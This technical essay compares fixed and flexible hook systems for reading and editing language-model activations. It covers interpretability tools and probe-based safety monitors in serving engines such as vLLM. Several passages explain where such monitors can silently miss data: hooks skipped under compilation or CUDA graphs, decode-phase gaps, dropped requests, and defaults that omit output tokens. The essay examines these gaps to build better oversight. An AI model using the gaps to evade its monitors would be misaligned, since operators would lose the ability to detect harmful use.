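# Fixed instrumentation points and flexible hooks for monitoring the internals of neural networks

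## What a hook is and what a monitor needs from it

A hook is a point in a program where other people can attach their own code. In a neural network, hooks give access to the numbers the network computes between its input and output. Researchers use these numbers to study how a model arrives at an answer, and some companies that serve models to the public now use them to detect harmful requests. Both uses require choosing where in the computation to attach code, and developers disagree about who should make that choice and when.

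### Activations, layers and modules

An activation is an array of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately.

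Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer as two additions. Let *x* be a token's vector as it enters the layer, and *X* the vectors of that token and all tokens before it. Leaving out a normalisation step that modern models apply ahead of each block, the layer computes

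*x*_mid = *x* + attention(*X*)

*x*_out = *x*_mid + feedforward(*x*_mid)

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples the next token from them.

The feed-forward and attention blocks also have internal activations. The feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the neuron activations. The attention block computes weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the output. A monitor could in principle read any of these, so an instruction to "attach to layer 20" must also specify which activations to read.

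Many developers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library in which models are built from modules. A module has a function named `forward`, which computes an output from an input, and usually has some learned parameters. Modules can contain other modules. The whole model is a module, as is each layer and each linear map inside a layer, and names such as `net.l0` record the nesting. The forward pass is one run of the whole model from input to output. Some steps of the computation have no module. In an example network in PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged) is a plain function call between two linear modules, so the network's list of modules includes the two linear maps but not the ReLU.

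### A forward hook, step by step

A forward hook is a user-written function that PyTorch calls when a module runs. The user registers it on the module with `register_forward_hook`, which returns a handle that the user can later use to remove the hook. Registering a hook doesn't require changing the module's code, so the module can be one that somebody else wrote.

A registered hook does nothing until the program calls the module. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a note on PyTorch's developer forum, the call first runs any pre-hooks, which may change the input, then `forward`, then the forward hooks. Each forward hook receives the module, its input and its output. If the hook returns nothing (`None` in Python), PyTorch keeps the output. If it returns a value, PyTorch replaces the output with that value, and the rest of the forward pass continues from it. The user removes the hook by calling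 `handle.remove()`.

Hooks run only if the program calls the module itself and not its `forward` function, because the wrapper around `forward` runs them. PyTorch can also register one function for every module at once, but this option is meant only for debugging and profiling, according to the reference page PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*.

A very small network can show the difference between reading and changing. Its only module doubles the input, and the network then applies a ReLU and sums the result.

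```python
def record(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.clone())       # returns None

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.tensor([2.0, 4.0])    # becomes the output

x = torch.tensor([1.0, -2.0])
handle = double.register_forward_hook(record)
total = torch.relu(double(x)).sum()    # 2
handle.remove()
```

Without a hook, the module turns [1, -2] into [2, -4], the ReLU gives [2, 0] and the sum is 2. With `record` attached after the doubling, the sum is still 2, and the list `saved` holds [2, -4]. The recording preserves the -4, which can't be recovered from the sum because an input of [1, -50] would also have produced 2. With `replace` attached instead, the ReLU receives [2, 4] and leaves both numbers unchanged, so the sum is 6. A hook that returns nothing can still change the result if it accidentally writes into the array.

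### Eager, compiled and recorded execution

The example assumes eager execution, in which Python sends the GPU one operation at a time and a hook can run between operations. This is PyTorch's usual mode, and it suits development, but it is slow for serving a large model. The CPU takes a little time to launch each kernel (the program the GPU runs for an operation), and this time adds up over many layers and tokens.

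In compiled execution, a compiler such as PyTorch's `torch.compile` traces the model's operations ahead of time and rewrites them into faster code. Much of the speedup comes from kernel fusion, which merges several operations into a single kernel. PyTorch (2026) gives the example of a multiplication, an addition and a sigmoid. Run separately, the three operations need three kernels and eight transfers of a full array to or from the GPU's main memory. The fused version needs one kernel and four transfers, because the two intermediate results stay in registers, the GPU's fastest and most short-lived storage, and never reach main memory. If a compiler fused the doubling and the ReLU in the small network above, the -4 would exist only briefly inside the kernel, and there would be no stored value to copy afterward.

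A CUDA graph reduces the overhead of launching GPU operations. The engine records a sequence of operations while running it once, then replays the whole sequence with a single command from the CPU. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* explains that every replay uses the same kernels, arguments and memory addresses, so new data has to go into the old addresses. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* warns that Python code inside the recorded section runs during the recording but not during the replays. This includes any ordinary forward hook.

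Compilation and CUDA graphs are separate techniques, and engines combine them. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, compiles each layer and then wraps the compiled code in CUDA graphs for part of its work, according to *PreFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for efficient serving.

What an inference engine records as a graph depends on the phase of generation. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, running a full forward pass for each. Decode is easy to record because every active request contributes exactly one token per step, so only the number of requests varies. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making such engines deterministic, describes the usual arrangement, in which the engine records graphs for a handful of batch sizes and pads a smaller batch up to the nearest one. Prompts vary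 far more in length, so recording enough graphs to cover them would take a lot of memory, and engines commonly launch prefill kernels one by one instead. However, the engines in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) record prefill too, in pieces that break at each attention operation. The prompt and the reply may therefore pass through the same layers by different execution paths, and a hook that works on one path may not run on the other.

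### What a monitor does with an activation

Here, a monitor is software that runs alongside a model in service and checks for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A second language model could read every conversation, but this can nearly double the cost of serving. The cheaper and now typical choice is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on activations from one layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest of these probes multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the sums over the tokens of the prompt, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Since the model has already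 computed the activations, the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra computation. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in versions of Gemini open to users.

A probe is specific to the point in the network where its developers trained it. For example, a probe might have weights [0, -1] and a threshold of 3. If it is attached to the small network after the doubling, it reads [2, -4], scores 4 and raises a flag. If it is attached one step later, after the ReLU, it reads [2, 0], scores 0 and raises no flag.

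*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first stage, a linear probe scores the conversation token by token as the reply streams to the user. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

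These uses require different things from a hook than research does. A researcher typically runs a limited number of prompts, needs access to many places in the network at once, often wants to change activations as well as read them, and can repeat a run that went wrong. The probes just described need access to only one or a few places, but they need it on every request and can't repeat a run that went wrong.

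A serving engine processes many users' tokens together, so a hook receives one large array. To read every request, the monitor has to track which rows belong to which request, even as requests finish and others take their rows. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which places monitoring inside vLLM, gives each request its own slot in GPU memory until the request ends. Engines also reuse stored results for text that many prompts share, so there may be no new activations to read for that text. The design therefore reads the prompt at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

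A monitor also has to receive activations as fast as the model produces them. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a model can produce activations faster than the connection between GPU and CPU can carry them. The operator of their library, DMI-Lib, can choose whether it then makes the model wait or skips some requests. Skipping is reasonable for gathering statistics, but it means a safety monitor doesn't read every request. Waiting slows replies for every user. One way to avoid both problems is to run the probe on the GPU and send only its score to the CPU.

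Reading a model's internals should not change its outputs. An operator may decide to stop a reply because the monitor flagged it, but all other replies should be the same as they would be without the monitor.

The last requirement, which gets less attention, is that a monitor should show when it has stopped working. Yu and colleagues do not include this among their goals for such a system, which are broad coverage, low overhead and flexibility under hardware limits. At a flag rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, a working probe leaves almost every exchange unflagged, and a probe that receives no data also produces no flags. On heavy traffic, an operator would probably notice if all flags stopped. A fault that affected only some requests, or only the decode phase, would be much easier to miss.

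### Three meanings of "fixed"

Disputes about fixed and flexible hooks are easy to get wrong because "fixed" can refer to where hooks can attach, when they are installed, or what the attached code may do. A tool can fix one of these and leave another flexible.

TransformerLens, a library for research on the internals of language models, lets users attach functions only at fixed places in the model. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, these places are named modules called HookPoints, each of which passes its input on unchanged unless a user attaches a function. For instance, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the HookPoint for the residual stream after block 5. The function can record, edit or replace the activation, and the user can keep it attached for a single run or for many.

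When a model runs under `torch.compile`, the user can attach an ordinary PyTorch forward hook to any module, but the timing matters. Constable (2023) writes in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that, by default, the compiler supports hooks installed before compilation and left unchanged, but does not detect later changes. In eager execution, the user can also install or change the hook at any time.

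DMI-Lib restricts what a hook's code can do. It also uses the name HookPoint, but for a different mechanism. A developer can insert a HookPoint anywhere in the model's PyTorch code by adding two lines, and it only copies the activation into a separate GPU buffer, to be analyzed later and elsewhere. Because the copy is a GPU operation, an engine can compile and record it with the rest of the model, which also fixes when the copy runs. This limits a researcher who wants to edit activations, but it mostly helps a monitor, because code that can only copy cannot replace an activation by mistake. The copying may still interfere with fusion.

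These choices lead to three positions. Advocates of a designed set want the tool or engine's developers to choose and name a limited list of places in advance, and users to attach only there. Advocates of flexible hooks want users to be able to attach to any module, or any operation inside one, whenever they need to, whether or not the model's author planned for it. Developers who take the third position choose places just as freely while building a monitor, then fix them in the model before it is compiled and deployed.

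## The case for a designed set of hook points

All transformers have the same basic parts, but developers name them differently in code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard source of code for open models, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). A researcher who attaches hooks by these names has to rewrite the experiment for each model.

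A name can also stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. Since version 4.54 of the library, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple containing the tensor. Code that took element 0 of the output used to get the activations for the whole batch of prompts, but now gets only those for the first prompt, without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

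Advocates of a designed set want a tool's developers to handle the differences between models once, so that its users don't have to. Each name in the set should refer to the same quantity in every model. An experiment written for one model then runs on another, and a second team can repeat a published result by attaching to the same name. A short list is also much easier to test than every operation in a model. Developers of serving engines have another reason to keep the list short, because any work they add to every request slows down all of their users.

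### Garcon's probe points

Anthropic's researchers designed a set of hook points when their models outgrew a single computer. They could attach PyTorch hooks to a small model in a notebook, but a large model's layers are spread across many GPUs in several machines, where a hook in the notebook can't reach them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the system they built instead.

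A researcher starts a Garcon server with the path to a model, connects to it from a notebook, and gets a set of "probe points", which are named places where the researcher can read or change a tensor. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` refers to the neuron activations in layer 4 after the nonlinear function, and `pre_activation` refers to the values before it. The researcher writes a function, attaches it to a probe point and runs the model. The function's return value has the same effect as a PyTorch hook's.

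A researcher using Garcon needs to know the name of an activation but not which machine holds it. Garcon runs one process per GPU. The first process receives the researcher's request and sends it to all the others, every process runs its share of the model, and the first process gathers whatever the function saved.

Elhage and colleagues restricted where a function could attach, but researchers could send the server any Python function. They allowed this because saving every activation of a large model would produce an enormous amount of data. Garcon saves only what a function specifies. A function can also reduce a tensor to a summary on the server, such as its length or its value at one token, before returning it, and can keep a running record across many inputs. To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers ran up to millions of training examples through a model while a function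 kept the ten strongest activations for each neuron. Returning the full activations for each example would have been orders of magnitude slower.

Garcon's names were not fully uniform, since the exact set of probe points could vary with a model's architecture and size. The researchers still came to use it for essentially all of their interpretability work. This included models small enough to fit in a notebook, partly because the interface was consistent and partly because an already running server saved them the time of loading a model.

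### TransformerLens and its HookPoints

Neel Nanda, a co-author of Garcon, later created TransformerLens for people who don't work at a company with that kind of infrastructure. In *Transformer Lens*, an older edition of the documentation, he writes that Garcon's interface heavily inspired the library's core features.

PyTorch's forward hooks attach only to modules, so they can't reach a plain function call such as the ReLU in the small network of the previous section. TransformerLens's HookPoints exist to give a hook somewhere to attach. With two of them, the small network would look like this:

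```python
def forward(self, x):
    pre = self.hook_pre(self.double(x))       # [2, -4]
    post = self.hook_post(torch.relu(pre))    # [2, 0]
    return post.sum()
```

Both values now have names. The example probe flagged [2, -4] but missed the same input one step later. Attaching the probe to `hook_pre` by name prevents a miscount of the modules from placing it at `hook_post`.

In a real model, the name also gives the layer and the block. `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` is the hook point for the query vectors in the first layer's attention block. The block compares each token's query with the "key" vectors of earlier tokens to compute how strongly the token attends to each of them.

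TransformerLens provides three ways to use these places:

- **Cache everything.** `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its output along with a dictionary of activations, so that `cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_q"]` holds the first layer's queries. A filter on the names limits what it saves, which matters for memory.
- **Hook one run.** `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of a name and a function, attaches the functions for one forward pass and then removes them. A researcher could use it to set one attention head to zero, or to replace an activation with the one that the model computed for a different prompt.
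- **Keep a hook in place.** `add_hook` attaches a function that stays for later runs, for instance during training. The user has to remove it, and a forgotten hook keeps acting on every run that follows.

All three depend on the model's code containing HookPoints, which Hugging Face's code lacks, so Nanda wrote his own transformer, HookedTransformer, with the HookPoints already in place. It has settings for the ways GPT-style models differ, and it loads each model's published weights into this one implementation. It came to support more than 40 open models. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, a user can change the model's name in the loading call and the rest of the interpretability code still works. The same page says that code serving so many models is hard to read, and it advises newcomers to start with a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2.

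A shared hook point name identifies a place in the computation, but two implementations can still produce different numbers there. HookedTransformer also adjusts a model's weights by default when it loads them. A team that wants to repeat a result therefore needs to know the library's version and settings as well as the name.

The names have also changed. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) renames the residual stream entering the first layer from `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old name still works as an alias, but Larson, the library's main maintainer, says he may drop the aliases in version 4. This is still better than the change that caught users of Hugging Face's layers unprepared, because TransformerLens's users can look up which name replaces which, and both work throughout version 3.

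### What a short list makes possible

Developers can test every kind of hook point if the permitted places form a fixed list, but not if hooks can go anywhere in the model. For example, *candle-mi*, an interpretability library written in Rust, uses TransformerLens's naming convention and lists 17 kinds of hook points, most of which exist once per layer. A test confirms that all 17 convert to their text names and back.

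The same list shows how to keep one meaning per name. It covers RWKV, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state and doesn't compute attention weights. The library can derive a comparable quantity, which is how much each earlier token contributes to the present one. It stores this under `rwkv.hook_effective_attn` rather than `attn.hook_pattern`, the name for ordinary attention weights, so that nobody compares the two by accident.

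A fixed list protects against misspellings only if the software rejects names that aren't on it, and the library doesn't. It treats any name it doesn't recognise as a custom place, so that developers can add their own. A misspelt name therefore causes no error when the user asks for it. An error can appear only when the user retrieves the activation, and only one of the two retrieval functions raises it.

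Dumas's own library, nnterp, supports the argument for designed names. Dumas built it on NNsight, which already lets users attach to any module of an unmodified Hugging Face model, but still added a set of designed names. With nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama and more than 50 model variants in all, whether the underlying code returns a tensor or a tuple.

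Because there are only a few such names, nnterp can test them each time it loads a model. It checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that, if the user has asked for attention weights, they sum to 1, and that changing an activation changes the model's output. Dumas says these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. He calls them sanity checks rather than guarantees, and says they may miss subtle errors.

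### Designed sets in serving software

Most people who have read activations from an open model have used a designed set, perhaps without realizing it. A Hugging Face model returns its logits, the scores for every token in the vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it also returns hidden states (the residual stream between layers) and attentions (the attention weights) if the caller asks for them. The caller can read these values but can't use them to intervene, because they arrive after the forward pass is over.

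Hugging Face's library produces these outputs with hooks. According to *model output tracing*, another page of the library's documentation, each model's author declares which class of module supplies each output, and the library attaches hooks to those modules and adds the collected values to the result. The library could attach hooks to other modules just as well, but users get a fixed set of outputs because the model's author has chosen them in advance.

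#### Hidden states from vLLM

vLLM's developers had to add a similar feature to an engine that serves many users at once. They wanted it mainly for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Some draft models work better when they can see the large model's hidden states, so people who train them need those hidden states in bulk.

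Until then, they had two poor options, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. They could run the model in Hugging Face's library, which is slower and produces hidden states slightly different from those vLLM will later compute. Or they could patch vLLM's internals and repair the patch whenever the internals changed.

The amount of data made a simple solution impractical. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and each number takes two bytes. For a text of about 8,000 tokens and four layers, that comes to

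8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 268 MB

for a single request. Most vLLM users never need any of it. The developers therefore made it a requirement that the feature add no overhead to vLLM's "hot path", the code that runs for every request, and they looked for parts of the engine that already did something similar.

They found two. vLLM could already pass hidden states from the large model to a draft model. It also had a KV cache, where each attention block stores vectors for the tokens it has processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and a type of plug-in called a connector that copies this cache elsewhere. The feature, included since version 0.18.0, combines them:

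1. The operator lists the layers to read when starting the server.
2. vLLM creates a dummy draft model and sends it the hidden states of those layers by the existing route.
3. The dummy model has one attention layer, which computes no attention. It only writes the hidden states into its own KV cache.
4. A connector saves the contents of that cache, in the basic version to a file on disk.
5. The response to the user's request includes the path of the file, which holds the token numbers and their hidden states.

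vLLM manages the dummy model's cache with the same code as any other, so it already knows how to allocate the memory and when to free it.

At launch, vLLM's hidden state extraction feature saved hidden states for the prompt only, and Schmitt-Ulms advised users to request a single output token. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now documents an option, `include_output_tokens`, that also saves the hidden states of generated tokens. It is off by default, and a client turns it on for each request. A monitor that relied on the default would get no hidden states from the model's answers.

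The developers met their requirement for operators who leave the feature off. When it is on, the hidden states take up GPU memory until the connector has saved them. The feature also uses the setting that normally names a real draft model, so it probably can't run alongside speculative decoding. And the operator has to disable chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that it doesn't hold up other users' replies. Schmitt-Ulms had expected the cache design to support chunked prefill, but according to the current documentation, the feature doesn't work with it.

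vLLM's documentation lists training, distillation (teaching a small model to imitate a large one) and offline analysis as uses for the feature. Monitoring isn't among them. The basic connector could supply data for a probe that checks conversations afterwards, but a probe that has to stop a reply while the user is reading it can't wait for a file whose path arrives with the response.

A name is only sure to have one meaning within a tool whose developers have enforced it, so the same phrase can also refer to different values in the two designed sets. vLLM returns the last layer's hidden states without the final normalisation step, while some Hugging Face models, according to the library's documentation, apply normalisation before returning theirs. A probe trained on "the last hidden state" from one library could therefore give wrong results on the other's, even with identical model weights.

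#### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM that offers a single kind of place, the residual stream at any layer, and lets the user change it as well as read it. Cooney, in *vLLM-lens*, the description of a package published from a UK government repository, says that its performance comes at the expense of flexibility. Users who want another kind of hook have to edit the source code, though he thinks a coding agent could do this easily, and he directs those who want more flexibility from the start to NNsight or TransformerLens.

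A request to vLLM-Lens can include a list of layers to read or a steering vector, which the plug-in adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The plug-in looks up where each request's tokens begin in the batch and applies an operation only to the rows of the request that included it. One user can therefore steer the model while another user in the same batch only reads from it.

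Choosing the residual stream as the hook point makes it easier to support models that run on several GPUs. When an engine splits a layer's arithmetic between GPUs, each GPU ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens can therefore read from just one GPU, but it has to apply a steering vector on all of them, because otherwise the copies would no longer match.

The developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 sample conversations, using computers with four H100 GPUs each.

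| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

The largest model has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest and took a little over twice as long on eight times as many GPUs. All of these models except Gemma use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which helps keep the times down. The times are good evidence that a researcher can run probes on the largest open models within minutes. They don't show how much time the probes add, because the developers didn't time the same evaluation without them.

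It is less clear how much of the speed comes from having a short list of hook points. In a test on one GPU with a model of 30 billion parameters, the developers found vLLM-Lens about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and 10.6 times as fast as the current version of NNsight for vLLM. TransformerLens doesn't run on vLLM, so that comparison mostly measures the difference between engines. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though 1.9 times slower on four. A tool with flexible hooks thus closed most of the gap, which suggests that much of it came from the older version's implementation.

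#### interp-engine

A designed set for serving can include more than the residual stream. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the software behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. The software runs on vLLM by default and has 34 standard hook points that users can read from and write to. Lin argues for standard points partly because they let researchers compare models like for like, and partly because a service that runs many models then needs no special code for each.

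The engine's developers compared its outputs with those of other interpretability tools and of Hugging Face's library for more than 50 models, and they plan to repeat the comparison periodically. They found several incorrect outputs in other tools and helped fix them. The comparison is the best evidence so far that a designed set of hook points is easier to check, although the developers were checking their own product. The errors are also a reason not to trust another tool's numbers just because its hook points have clear names.

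Operators can speed up the engine by naming in advance the points they will need. Lin gives the example of a user who asks for the residual stream and the attention points, and chooses the fastest mode, which uses more GPU memory. Trading memory for speed could in principle also work for hooks placed anywhere, as long as users choose them before the engine starts.

### The work of adding an architecture

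Critics object that someone has to write code for every new architecture before anyone can use the designed names on it. Dumas grants that TransformerLens gives researchers consistent names and reliable hooks, but argues that it requires a manual implementation of each architecture, which may differ subtly from the original and can't use optimisations specific to that architecture. A researcher who wants to study a model in the week of its release may have to wait for that code or write it.

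Larson, a TransformerLens maintainer, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the library's first two versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, requests for particular models piled up, and each reimplementation could introduce bugs. At the release of version 2, the library covered about two dozen model families.

The TransformerLens maintainers responded by keeping the designed hook names and dropping their reimplementation of the models. In version 3, a short adapter for each architecture places uniform hook points on Hugging Face's own model. Larson reports that this covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists HookedTransformer as deprecated, with removal due in the next major version.

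This answers much of the objection, because an adapter is far less work than an implementation. Someone still has to decide which tensor in a new model should get an existing name, and that decision gets harder as architectures diverge. For example, some recent models carry several residual streams in parallel, and Lin's engine needed new points for them. In a model with four streams, "the residual stream after layer 5" could mean any one of them or some combination.

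Larson is working on a tool that would have Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft the adapter for a new architecture. The maintainers also have a test suite that compares each adapted model's outputs with the original's. This is a good check on a reimplementation, where an arithmetic error usually changes the output. It is a much weaker check on an adapter, because an unmodified model gives the same output even if a name is attached to the wrong tensor.

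## The case for hooks that attach anywhere

Advocates of flexible hooks want to study new architectures without waiting for a tool to support them, and to reach values that no tool's developers have named. Their tools attach to any value the model's own code computes.

Supporters of flexible hooks mainly argue that nobody knows in advance which computation will matter. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in the text it is asked to process. The monitor's settings for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B list 41 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) in 13 layers, a list no one could have written before running experiments on the model.

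Reading activations without changing them may not find the right place either. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how the open model Pythia-6.9B handles sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained a linear probe at every layer and token position to predict the pronoun's gender, and the probes reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere. They also trained interventions that swapped part of an activation between sentences with male and female names, and these made the model switch pronouns in far fewer places. A probe can therefore score perfectly on an activation that plays no part in the model's answer. This matters more for research into causes than for monitoring, which requires only a value that predicts harm.

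These examples show that many attachment points are useful, but not that they must be unlimited. TransformerLens has hook points for every head's queries and keys and for the output of every block, so its users could have run both experiments on a supported model. The examples are a much stronger argument against a list as short as vLLM-Lens's, which offers only the residual stream.

Fixed instrumentation points help only if someone has defined them for the architecture being studied. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) discusses image captioning systems and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which often combine several networks with several inputs and outputs and rarely fit tools that expect a single language model.

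Advocates also want to study the model that people run, not a version rewritten for research. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, notes that TransformerLens's reimplementation supported neither efficient text generation nor models split across several devices. TransformerLens now attaches to Hugging Face's own code, so this objection is much weaker. But companies often run models in engines such as vLLM, which have their own implementation of each model. A hook must attach inside the engine to record exactly what users' requests produce.

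### Hooks on any module

PyTorch's own hooks are the simplest flexible tool, and they can reach whatever enters or leaves a module.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 makes the model reverse its meaning, so that it continues with "lie", for instance, and not "truth". With ordinary hooks, the experiment looks roughly like this:

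```python
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
place = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10      # -1 is the last token

handle = place.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
result = lm(**tokenizer("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
```

The module `down_proj` multiplies the neuron activations by the second matrix of the feed-forward block. The pre-hook overwrites those activations in place before the module runs. This works only because Llama's code happens to implement the second multiplication as a module.

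Using hooks directly takes more bookkeeping as an experiment grows. A researcher who wants to read values at ten places in a network and change values at two has to write the hook functions, store what they collect, and remember to remove every hook. Several libraries handle this work while still using PyTorch's hooks underneath.

One of them is baukit, which David Bau released in 2022. It provides shortcuts for recording and editing activations in a model running on the researcher's own computer. Bau later co-wrote the NNsight paper.

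#### pyvene

In pyvene, the user describes an intervention with a dictionary that gives the layer, the component (such as `mlp_output`, the output of the feed-forward block) and the type of change. The library then attaches getter hooks, which save activations, and setter hooks, which overwrite them. The user can save the description to a file and publish it on Hugging Face along with the model, so another team can load the intervention without copying code.

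This format suits experiments that combine several runs. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model processes "The capital of Spain is". At layer 3, pyvene replaces the activation for "capital" with the one for "language" from a second prompt, and the activation for "Spain" with the one for "Italy" from a third. "Italian" is then among the model's five most likely next words, although none of the three prompts was about the language of Italy.

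pyvene also deals with a limitation of ordinary hooks. A recurrent network calls the same module once for each step of its input, so an ordinary hook meant for step 6 would change every step. pyvene keeps a count for each hook and acts only at the requested step. The same problem arises when a language model generates text, so pyvene can limit an intervention to chosen decoding steps too.

#### TDHook

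TDHook stores activations in a TensorDict, a container for named groups of tensors that can hold the many inputs and outputs of a composite model. The user lists what to read and what to change, and receives placeholders for the results. TDHook then registers the hooks, runs the model, fills in the placeholders and removes the hooks. It can also stop the forward pass after any layer, which saves computation when a probe uses only an early activation.

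The library includes more than 25 ready-made methods, and Poupart reports that it works with any PyTorch model. However, it still depends on module hooks. Its reference pages, tdhook (2025), list access to the operations inside a module as future work, with NNsight as the example to follow.

### NNsight and the intervention graph

NNsight lets a researcher write an intervention as if the model's activations were already available. Once NNsight has wrapped the Llama model, the three-neuron experiment needs no hook function and no removal:

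```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    place.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = lm.output.save()
```

The indented block is the tracing context. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, its lines don't compute anything when Python first reaches them. `place.input` is a placeholder, and NNsight records each operation the user applies to it. When the block ends, NNsight combines the recorded operations with the model's computation and runs both together. It discards intermediate values unless the user marks them with `.save()`.

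Because nothing runs until the block ends, a mistake might show up late. NNsight can catch many mistakes earlier by using a PyTorch feature that works out the shape and data type of each tensor without computing its values.

#### Getters, setters and the rule against cycles

The recorded operations form an intervention graph. To define it, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first describe the model as a graph

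*C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*)

where *V* is the set of values, *A* is the set of operations (modules, in NNsight), and *E* is the set of arrows between them. Each arrow leads from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. An edit by the user is a second graph of the same kind, *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*). Two further sets of arrows connect the edit to the model:

getters: *G* ⊆ *V* × *A′*

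setters: *S* ⊆ *V′* × *A*

A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the edit, and a setter carries a value from the edit back to an operation in the model. In the Llama example, a getter carries the neuron activations to an operation that sets three of them to 10, and a setter carries the changed activations to `down_proj`.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, or some operation would require its own result before it could start. Suppose a getter leads from the model's value *v* to the edit's operation *a′*, and a setter leads from the edit's value *v′* to the model's operation *a*. Under this rule, no path of arrows may lead from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*.

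For example, an edit can't use the output of layer 20 to change the input of layer 5 in the same run. Layer 20's output depends on layer 5, so there would be a path from *a* to *v*. The second half of the rule prevents the same kind of loop inside the edit. Getters and setters belong to a particular edit, so a researcher can still change layer 5 and separately save the output of layer 20 to see the effect.

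#### Sending an experiment to another computer

An intervention graph is data, so a researcher can save it as a text file, keep old versions and send it to another machine. With the option `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded for researchers. NDIF runs the experiment on the machines that host the model and returns only the saved values. Sharing one model between many users also raises safety questions.

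Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because research had fallen behind the best available models. They looked at 184 interpretability papers and compared the largest open model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. The researchers suggest that engineering difficulties and the cost of hardware were part of the reason. A flexible hook on its own helps only with the engineering, since a researcher still needs enough GPUs to load the model.

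### What current releases of NNsight do

Later releases keep the tracing context but run the user's code in a different way. NDIF's *nnsight*, the project's description of release 0.6.2, gives the following sequence:

1. When Python reaches the `with` block, NNsight captures the code inside it and leaves the block at once.
2. NNsight runs the captured code in a worker thread, a separate strand of the same program.
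3. When the code asks for a module's output, the thread waits.
4. When the forward pass reaches that module, a PyTorch hook supplies the output to the thread, which then continues.

The user's code now receives real tensors instead of placeholders, so it can print a value or branch on it with an ordinary `if` statement.

This design replaces the rule against cycles with a rule that code must access activations in the order the model computes them. If the code requests layer 5 and then layer 2, layer 2 has already run and its output is no longer available, so NNsight reports an out-of-order error. A researcher who wants to write a late layer's activation into an early layer needs two runs, one to save the activation and one to insert it. NNsight can group both runs into one session.

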